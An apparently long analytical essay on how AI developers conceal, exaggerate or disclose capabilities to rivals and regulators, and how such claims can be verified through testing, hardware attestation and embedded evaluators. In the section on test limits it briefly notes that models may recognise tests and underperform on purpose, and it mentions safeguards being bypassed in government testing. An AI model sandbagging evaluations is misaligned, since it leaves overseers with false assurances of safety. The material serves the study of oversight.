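Concealment can also reveal what a rival is working on. Physicists in several countries published their work on nuclear fission until about 1940, when American scientists began to withhold their results. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the American papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin, arguing that the United States must be working on a bomb. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing on a promising method would give its rivals similar reason to think it was pursuing that method in secret.

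### AI companies taken by surprise

At least three times since 2022, a release has shown leading AI companies that a competitor was closer, or further ahead, than they had assumed, much as Sputnik did for the United States.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had comparable language models that it had not released widely, so it probably learned less about OpenAI's capability than about OpenAI's willingness to release a chatbot and the public's demand for one. Google's management declared a "code red". In January 2023, *The New York Times* reported on an internal presentation that described Google's plans to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its fairness reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March.

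That April, Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment by members of her team, who concluded that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards. Her account and the newspaper reports differ on how much caution Google gave up. But a plan to accept more risk is evidence that Google changed its precautions as well as its timetable.

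The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the model, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, on 31 January and let people use it for free. The date is only weak evidence that R1 sped up the release, because Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away.

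In the following months OpenAI also decided to release an open-weight model. In July it postponed the release to run more safety tests, then released the model in August. R1 may have influenced the decision to release an open-weight model, but competition did not prevent the extra testing.

Other evidence from that spring supports the opposite conclusion. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competition. Nobody has shown that R1 in particular was responsible, and several American rivals were releasing strong models at the time. The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The new version allows it to relax some requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised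 to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. This provision is a milder, written form of what the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did when they saw a rival choose Unsafe.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants, and moved people from other products to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, although its executives said the model had been in development for months. There is no public evidence that the code red shortened safety testing.

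In all three episodes, companies changed their priorities within weeks, and at least some of them hurried. Only the episode after ChatGPT's release offers direct evidence that a company decided to accept more risk because of a particular rival. This difference may reflect what outsiders can see more than what companies did. Model releases are public, but cuts to testing become public only if an employee talks, and newspapers don't report testing that goes ahead as planned.

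These companies were also reacting to products that anyone could try. They could measure the gap themselves, and the rival had already committed itself by releasing the model. If they heard about an unreleased model, they would be able to check less of what they heard, but they would have more time to act on it.

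## Why developers conceal, exaggerate or play down

Most of what outsiders hear about an unreleased model comes from the company that built it, and the company usually cares how they react. To predict how a statement is likely to be slanted, it helps to ask what listeners would do if they believed it, and whether the company would want that. For example, a company may want investors to think a model is exceptional but regulators to think it is ordinary.

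In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the best-known account of this problem, Fearon (1995) asks why two states ever fight when both would lose less by agreeing on who would probably win and settling accordingly. One of his answers is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions. It may also hide its strength, because an enemy that knows about a weapon can prepare for it. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to states competing for advanced AI, though it puts more weight on Fearon's other answer, that states cannot always commit to keeping a bargain.

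### Why rivals ignore each other's claims

Suppose a developer is strong or weak, and its rival thinks there is a 30% chance that it is strong. The rival can drop out, or spend 20 to compete for a prize worth 100. It would win 10% of the time against a strong developer and 50% of the time against a weak one. If the rival knew the developer was strong, it would drop out, because it would lose an average of 10 by competing. If it knew the developer was weak, it would compete and gain an average of 30.

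Suppose the developer announces that it is strong. A weak developer would say this as readily as a strong one, because it loses nothing by saying so and its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 100% if the rival dropped out. The rival therefore learns nothing, so it still puts the chance that the developer is strong at 30% and competes for an average gain of 18.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In Fearon's model of two states in a dispute, if a state loses nothing by making announcements, its opponent makes the same demand whatever the state says, and the risk of war does not change.

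To be believed, a strong developer has to do something that a weak one would not copy. In this example, a weak developer gains 50 if its rival exits, while a strong one gains only 10 because it would win 90% of the time anyway. The signal therefore works only if the weak developer would have to give up more than 50 to send it and the strong one less than 10. If both had to give up 30, only the weak developer would gain by sending it. A live demonstration might meet this condition, because it is easy for a company that has the model and close to impossible for one that doesn't.

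An honest warning may also be ignored if a bluffer would have given the same one. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Fearon argues that German leaders knew the Russians would have said much the same if they had been bluffing. A developer that discovers a real danger in a training method its rivals also use has a similar problem convincing them, because they know it would benefit if they slowed down.

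Cheap talk works better when two sides want similar things. A developer with low enmity loses little if its rival wins safely, so it has little reason to raise a false alarm, and the rival has more reason to believe its warnings. Fearon also notes that states that deal with each other often enough may tell the truth to protect their reputations.

### Khrushchev's missiles

In November 1957, Nikita Khrushchev told an American reporter that the Soviet Union had more and better missiles than the United States, and challenged the Americans to a "shooting match" to prove it (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009, *Nikita Khrushchev challenges United States to a missile "shooting match"*). He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that the first Soviet intercontinental missile went on combat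 duty in January 1960, and that the country had deployed only two by the end of that year. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

Many Americans believed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles, which is odd if cheap talk between rivals teaches nothing. One likely reason is that he made them just after Sputnik. Nobody could fake a satellite in orbit, and it proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, though not that it had built many. That proof made his claims about the missiles, which nobody could check, more believable. An AI company that has just released an impressive model can benefit in the same way when it talks about the next one.

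Some of Khrushchev's listeners also had their own reasons to believe him. In late 1957 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, while the US Air Force estimated 500. The Arms Control Association says that high estimates benefited the Air Force as an institution and the Democratic politicians who quoted them, but that their motives are hard to establish. Part of the confusion was innocent, because many people took estimates of what the Soviet Union could deploy as forecasts of what it would deploy.

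Khrushchev's boasts may have deterred the United States in some crises, but they also helped start the American build-up described in the previous section. Mahnken (2020) nevertheless suggests in *Selective Disclosure* that the United States should sometimes hint at weapons it does not have, or show off abandoned projects, so that its competitors waste money on countermeasures. Such bluffs are riskier in an AI race, where a rival that believes in an imaginary breakthrough may drop its precautions.

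### Four ways to slant a statement

AI developers talk to more audiences than Khrushchev did, and each audience can reward a different slant.

| Slant | Likely audience | What the speaker might gain | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating capability | Investors, recruits, rivals it hopes to deter | Money, staff, a rival that gives up | Regulators hear it too, and rivals may speed up instead |
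| Understating capability | Regulators, rivals it hopes to lull | Fewer obligations, more time before rivals react | Investors and recruits hear it too |
| Overstating safety | Regulators, customers, worried staff | Permission to release, sales | An accident or a leak can expose it |
| Overstating the danger, or a rival's progress | Governments, the public | Attention, subsidies, rules that suit it | The alarm may lead to strict rules for everyone |

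The last row covers statements that can be read as admitting a danger or as praising the model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would misuse it. Some critics called this a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is very good. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This suggests that OpenAI overestimated the risk, but not that it was pretending to be worried.

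A statement that serves a developer's interests can also be true. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that America's lead over China in AI was not wide and was narrowing. In the same document, it asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The claim plainly supported these requests, but it is also broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average.

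The table shows the direction in which a statement is likely to err, and the next step is to look for statements that go the other way. A company that admits to a regulator that its model failed a safety test is more believable because the admission is against its interests. Comparing what a company tells different audiences about the same model is also useful, though a difference doesn't prove that anyone planned it. Mahnken describes how acquisition staff in weapons programmes show off new systems to protect their funding, while security staff try to keep the systems hidden. The fundraising and policy departments of an AI company might contradict each other for similar reasons.

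### When a firm would rather reveal a breakthrough

When a developer can prove a claim, it has to decide whether to do so. In three economic models of research races, that decision depends on how the rival would react.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to build a product. Each can use existing technology or look for a better method first. A firm that finds the method can patent it and license it to the rival, or keep it secret.

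Suppose two firms are racing to build a product. Building it directly takes four years on average. Finding a better method takes two years, but building then takes only six months. Both firms start by looking for the method. If one reveals that it has found the method, the other expects the race to end soon. If the other firm kept looking, it would have a 20% chance of finding the method in time and then an even chance of winning, or 10% overall. It therefore abandons its research and switches to building the product directly, which gives it an 11% chance.

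Secrecy keeps the rival searching for something the first firm already has. Patenting brings in a licence fee, but the rival will pay less for a licence once it knows it should switch. With these numbers, the firm hides its method if the prize is worth more than about 35 times what a firm spends on the race in a year. This assumes the law always lets a firm keep using a method it discovered in secret, even if a rival later patents it. If that defence succeeds less than about 86% of the time, firms patent the method however large the prize.

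The product arrives after 1.25 years on average when the firms share the method, and after 1.45 years when they hide it. Kim and Poggi count the delay from hiding it as a loss, and they warn against very large prizes and very strong protection for secrets. But their model doesn't include accidents. If the product were dangerous, the delay might be welcome, and the rival's rush to market would be more worrying.

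A firm may also reveal its results to drive a rival out. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader that completes the first stage of its research before a follower does. Each firm's first-stage result is a number x between 0 and 1, and its finished product will be worth (1 + x)/2 on average. Suppose finishing the product costs 0.45 and, if both firms finish, competition leaves each with 60% of its product's value.

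A follower with a result of 0.4 would make 0.25 if the leader gave up, but would lose 0.03 if the leader carried on. It will therefore quit if it is convinced that the leader will carry on. Disclosure is convincing because a leader that planned to give up would not bother to disclose. But disclosure also gives the follower information, which it might use, for example, to close half the gap between their results.

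| Leader's result | Follower's result after disclosure | Follower's expected profit | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.475 | −0.01 | Quits |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | +0.05 | Stays |

A leader facing this follower would want to reveal a fairly good result and hide an excellent one. Gill finds this pattern when the finished products compete only weakly and finishing them is moderately expensive. If competition is strong, the follower assumes that a silent leader is continuing the project anyway, so the leader gains nothing by revealing its result.

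Gill assumes that the leader can prove its result, but real announcements are often harder to verify. He cites a survey of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, which found that 22% were announced at least a year before they went on sale. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced programs it had not yet written.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies how much two firms spend as they compete for a patent. Each firm needs two breakthroughs to win and can change its spending at any moment. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without explaining how, for example by filming a working prototype, but it cannot prove that it hasn't made one.

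When a firm learns that its rival has made a breakthrough, it works less if it is now behind and harder if the two are now level. In a race with a difficulty of 0.1 on Kocourek's scale, where both firms can see each other's progress, his equations imply that a firm without a breakthrough cuts its effort by 29% when the other makes one, while a firm that already has one raises its effort by 48%. A firm therefore never reveals its breakthrough after its rival has revealed one, because the news would only make the rival work harder.

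If neither firm has disclosed a breakthrough yet, the choice depends on how difficult the research is. Below about 0.11 on the difficulty scale, firms stay silent because the rival will probably catch up soon. Above about 0.17, a firm discloses its breakthrough at once because the rival is likely to stay behind for a long time. In between, each firm would prefer the other to go first, and they decide at random whether to disclose. Firms do only around half of one per cent better when they can choose than when everyone must disclose, and Kocourek counts only the firms' own profits.

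These results suggest that leading AI developers should be rather secretive with each other, because the prize is large, they protect most of their methods as trade secrets, and rivals tend to catch up within months. Yet they frequently announce results. These announcements are probably meant for customers, investors and recruits, whom the three models leave out, though rivals see them too.

### When silence counts as bad news

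Governments sometimes hope that developers will disclose safety information voluntarily. The theoretical case for this comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981).

Suppose three developers have models whose safety is worth 90, 50 and 40 to a customer. Each developer can prove its own figure for free, and nobody can forge a proof. If they all stayed silent, the customer could not tell them apart and would value each at the average, 60. The best developer would rather prove that its figure is 90. The customer then values the two silent ones at 45, so the middle developer proves that its figure is 50. The customer then knows that the last developer's figure is 40. Economists call this unravelling. If it works, the customer learns all three figures without the government having to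 act.

Small changes to the example stop it from working.

| Situation | Who discloses | How the customer values a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is free | 90 and 50 | 40 |
| Proof costs 20 | Only 90 | 45 |
| Half of all developers have no test results | Only 90 | 54 |
| Proving 90 gives away secrets worth 55 | Nobody | 60 |

If proof costs 20, the middle developer stays silent, because paying for proof would leave it with 30. The worst developer gains from this silence because the customer can't tell the two apart.

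In the third row, any developer has an even chance of having no results to show, whatever its model is worth. The customer therefore cannot assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad result, so the middle and worst developers can stay silent and pass for ones that never ran the test. This is a serious problem for AI, because outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run. A legal duty to run a particular test would help even if the law did not require the company to publish the result, because customers could then treat silence as a sign of a bad result.

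In the last row, the best developer would end up with only 35 if it disclosed, because rivals would copy its secrets. Even the worst developer gets more than that by staying silent. All the developers therefore stay silent, and the safest one looks no better than average. A company might be in this position if it could prove that its safeguards work only by showing how they work, and people who took its silence as a sign of guilt would be wrong.

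Evidence on disclosure from other markets is mixed. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of food labelling in which companies with good products disclosed voluntarily, while those with bad ones often did not. Prominent hygiene grades improved practices in restaurants. Published ratings of doctors and hospitals also changed behaviour, but some providers improved their figures by choosing patients who were easier to treat.

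### What buyers do with partial information

Erlei and colleagues also tested how people use partial information about AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins.

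The systems were simulated. Good ones were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which economists call lemons, were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants did not know how many.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. The lemons with high scores represented products that do well on a benchmark but badly in real use. A final group of 30 participants, who each had nine lemons and one good system, also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty.

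| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a system with a high score is right | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (could be chance) |

Accuracy scores did not make people use AI more often, but they helped people choose better systems when they did use it. With six lemons, this nearly made up for having twice as many lemons as in the first row. With nine lemons, a high score was a poor guide, because high-scoring lemons outnumbered high-scoring good systems three to one. Many participants kept using the AI systems, although someone who could answer correctly 55% of the time, the rate Erlei and colleagues expected from earlier studies, would have done better to ignore them.

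Full information raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no information. But people with full information used AI for only 58% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment.

The experiment supports requiring companies to publish even an imperfect measure, provided that most products on the market are decent. It is weaker evidence of how developers behave, because no seller in it chose what to reveal. The lemons were also unrealistically bad. All three tasks had two possible answers, so a customer could have been right 85% of the time by doing the opposite of what a lemon recommended. Participants were buying help with a task, whereas a rival or regulator who misreads a benchmark may get a much larger decision wrong.

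### True numbers that mislead

Outright lies about AI systems are hard to prove and may be fairly rare. More often, developers report a true number that measures something other than what the audience has in mind.

Suppose a developer's new model scores 60% on a benchmark with one harness and 95% with another. A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model and manages its memory. The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and the higher score comes from one that the developer designed for its own model.

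Both scores are accurate. The 60% score is the right one for comparing the model with a rival's, and the 95% score shows what it can do with the developer's own tools. If the developer advertises only the higher score, a rival that compares it with its own standard score will overestimate the developer's lead by 35 points. In the race models, such a mistake can change how many precautions a developer takes. But the advertisement alone would not show that the developer meant to deceive anyone.

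A company can mislead more by choosing among many results than by choosing between two. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of beating the other on any of 20 benchmarks. A company that chooses which five results to publish can show its model winning all five more than 99% of the time.

Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which version's score to advertise. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta's announcement called it experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before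 the launch. If 27 equally good variants are scored with some random error, the best score will be about two standard deviations too high on average. LMArena disputed parts of the study.

Sometimes a developer's claim becomes misleading mainly because of how other people repeat it. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the technical report that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. After R1 came out in January 2025, many people repeated the figure as the cost of building R1, or even of the company's whole AI effort, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

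The research firm SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. This estimate is consistent with the original figure, because renting chips for one training run costs far less than buying all the chips a company uses. The head of Scale AI, an American company that supplied data to DeepSeek's competitors, said without giving proof that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips that it could not discuss because of US export controls. DeepSeek gained from looking efficient, and its American competitors had reasons to suggest that it was less efficient than it looked, but these interests are not enough to determine who was right.

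Safety tests can reverse the usual incentive to show a model at its best. Many developers' safety frameworks require expensive safeguards if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. A developer that tests half-heartedly is less likely to find that its model has crossed one. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. Ten attempts will reveal at least one success only 40% of the time, while a hundred will do so more than 99% of the time. A company that stopped after ten could therefore often report truthfully that the model never succeeded in its tests.

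The choice of harness can matter as much as the number of attempts. A model that would cross a danger threshold with a good harness might stay below it with a poor one. A useful check is therefore to compare how a company tests its models for marketing with how it tests them for danger. If it uses its best tools and many attempts only for marketing, its safety results are probably too reassuring, even if it was just short of time or its safety team lacked access to the best tools.

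Developers do not always follow this incentive. In 2025, the companies that could not rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons said so and accepted the burden of extra safeguards. Showing that a company deliberately tested its models weakly would require evidence of what its staff knew and intended, such as internal messages or an employee's testimony, much as the evidence of what Khrushchev knew and intended came from his son.

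## Checking that a disclosure is true

A developer that wants others to believe its claims about its AI systems usually has to let someone check them. Outsiders can check some claims with little cooperation, because anyone can test a model that is on sale and satellites can photograph data centres without the owner's permission. Other claims, such as that the developer has no secret project, are hard to check even with its help.

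| Claim | How to check it | What the check can miss | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power the developer has | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales | Rented chips, and what the chips are doing | Very little |
| What a released model can do | Buy access and test it | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out | Very little |
| What an unreleased model can do | Test it under an agreement with the developer | The same, plus anything there was no time to test | How far ahead the developer is |
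| How carefully it trains its models | Read training records and talk to staff | Whatever nobody wrote down or mentioned | Training methods |
| That it has no hidden project | Account for all its chips and staff | Small projects, or work done elsewhere | Nearly everything |

### Computing power and released models

Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large data centres from satellite images and public documents. Power limits how many chips a site can run, but satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for checking this, which has not yet been implemented in full. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on, and inspectors would compare a sample of these records with the developer's account of its training. If 5% of the chips had taken part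 in an undeclared run, inspectors who checked 90 chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the surrounding safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models.

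Each company therefore published something unflattering about itself, which makes the results more believable. But the models were already on sale, so neither company learned what the other was holding back. Their cooperation was also limited. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, though it said access for safety testing would continue.

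### Testing a model before release

Outsiders who test an unreleased model depend on the developer for access, time and often permission to publish. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. It used five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR 2026). METR did not check whether Anthropic had kept to its own safety thresholds, and Anthropic could edit the summary before publication. A reader told only that an independent group had tested the model might assume a much broader and more independent review.

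Governments do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their findings in November. The institutes got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. A government institute can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a company's own testers may lack, but it too has mostly relied on companies to give access voluntarily. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may stop cooperating if an institute spreads their information too widely, and that leaked test results could steer competitors towards research they would otherwise have overlooked.

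One evaluator can also examine several rivals' models without any of the rivals showing its models to the others. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers).

### Why tests give only a lower bound

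Tests are better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe. A model that passes a fair test of a dangerous skill has that skill, but one that fails may still have it if the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests, so a model might also underperform on purpose.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how evaluators estimate the danger an AI model poses. It places all dangers on one scale, on which each AI model has a true level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects a danger. If tests never raise false alarms, the estimate can fall below the true level but never above it.

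Let r(u) be the sensitivity of the tests at level u, which depends on how many good tests cover that part of the scale. The probability of missing that a model has crossed a threshold y* is

exp(−∫r(u)du), with the integral running from y* to y.

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level can reveal that the model has crossed the threshold. The table uses the paper's illustrative numbers for a model that has reached level 10.

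| Tests and threshold | Chance of a miss with sensitive tests (r = 2) | Chance of a miss with weak tests (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Even coverage, threshold at 5 | under 0.01% | 8% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 5 | 9% | 41% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 8 | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the quality of the tests below level 6 makes no difference. A developer could have an excellent record of measuring weaker models and still be barely able to detect the danger it has promised to watch for. Moving all the tests above the threshold would not solve this, because nobody would then see a model approaching it.

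The assumption of no false alarms is generous, because a model can pass a test without having the skill if the answers were in its training data or it exploited a bug in the scoring.

In 2026, some models became too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. It did not regard its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust either. When a model completes nearly all the tasks in a set, the estimate depends on a few failures and on assumptions about harder tasks that nobody has written. In March, a change to such assumptions lowered METR's figures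 for recent models by up to 20%.

More access does not always show whether a disclosure is true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data and interviews with staff. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic could not have given a regulator the true figure for the acceleration, even if required to, because it did not know the figure.

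### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money. Part of the reason is that each side fears the other will cheat. A state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors in, but inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base.

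Inspections under an agreement must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows how the two can conflict. Suppose developer B promises developer A not to start a certain training run. Starting it secretly would cost B 1 and have a 10% chance of quick success, worth 50, so cheating gains B 4 on average. The agreement is worth 10 to the two developers together, and A can pass some of this to B for as long as B complies. If the run succeeds, everyone notices and B loses its share. If it hasn't succeeded, A detects it with probability τ, and B loses its share then too. A cheating B therefore loses its share with probability 0.1 + 0.9τ.

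| Value to A of the secrets it learns | Most that A can offer B | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | At least 33% |
| 6τ | 10 − 6τ | At least 56% |
| 8τ | 10 − 8τ | No rate works |

In the last row, light inspections don't deter B from cheating, while thorough ones give A so much to exploit that it can't offer B enough in return. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed no other secrets, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

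Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. Because of the obstruction, other countries could not confirm that the programmes had stopped, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers had most success in limiting large warships, which spies could count from outside.

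The severity of the trade-off depends on which other secrets an inspection could expose. Data centres are an easier case because, a bit like warships, they are large, few in number and visible from outside. Training is a much worse case, because the records that show how carefully a company trained a model also show rivals how to build one.

The trade-off appeared in METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would worsen the risks that worried METR.

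The race models support his worry, but the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. They still learned something useful. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

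METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Proving a claim without showing the secret

Some designs are meant to avoid the trade-off by proving one fact and revealing nothing else. The simplest is a commitment, which programmers use every day. A developer runs a file of test results through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. If the developer later releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered the results, but this can't show that the developer recorded them honestly in the first place.

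A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it. In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved in under 15 minutes that an output came from a particular language model with 13 billion parameters, whose weights stayed hidden. Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Another 2024 system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Leading language models are thousands of times larger and need a great many training steps, so such proofs have only been proposed for them.

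Secure hardware is a faster way to check a disclosure. A sealed part of a computer can run an evaluator's private tests on a developer's private model and sign the score, without either side seeing the other's files. *Attestable Audits* (2025) demonstrated this with Meta's openly available Llama 3.1. Anyone relying on the score has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

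In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for arms control inspectors to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead and through another already known to be real, then compares the results. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with a count that a genuine warhead will bring up to a fixed total. A real warhead therefore produces a uniform result that reveals nothing about its design, while a fake leaves a pattern. The inspector chooses which set of detectors to use on which warhead, so the owner can't load one set to suit a fake. A 2016 experiment showed that the method worked on metal cubes standing in for warheads.

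All these methods require a precisely defined claim, such as "this model scored 40% on this test." Judging a vaguer claim, such as "we trained this model carefully," still requires people with access to the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack drew attention to the dangers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

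Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on those terms. The terms of earlier reviews were very different. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of that document under older terms. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's study of research speed also began before the pledge, and McCandlish describes it as separate work.

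On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the company had signed agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The other two are the nonprofit Transluce and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. Their terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the excerpts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

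| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legal secrets or details of model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
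| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but cannot veto | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can prove it independently | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

Anthropic's arrangement is much closer to what the two chief executives promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

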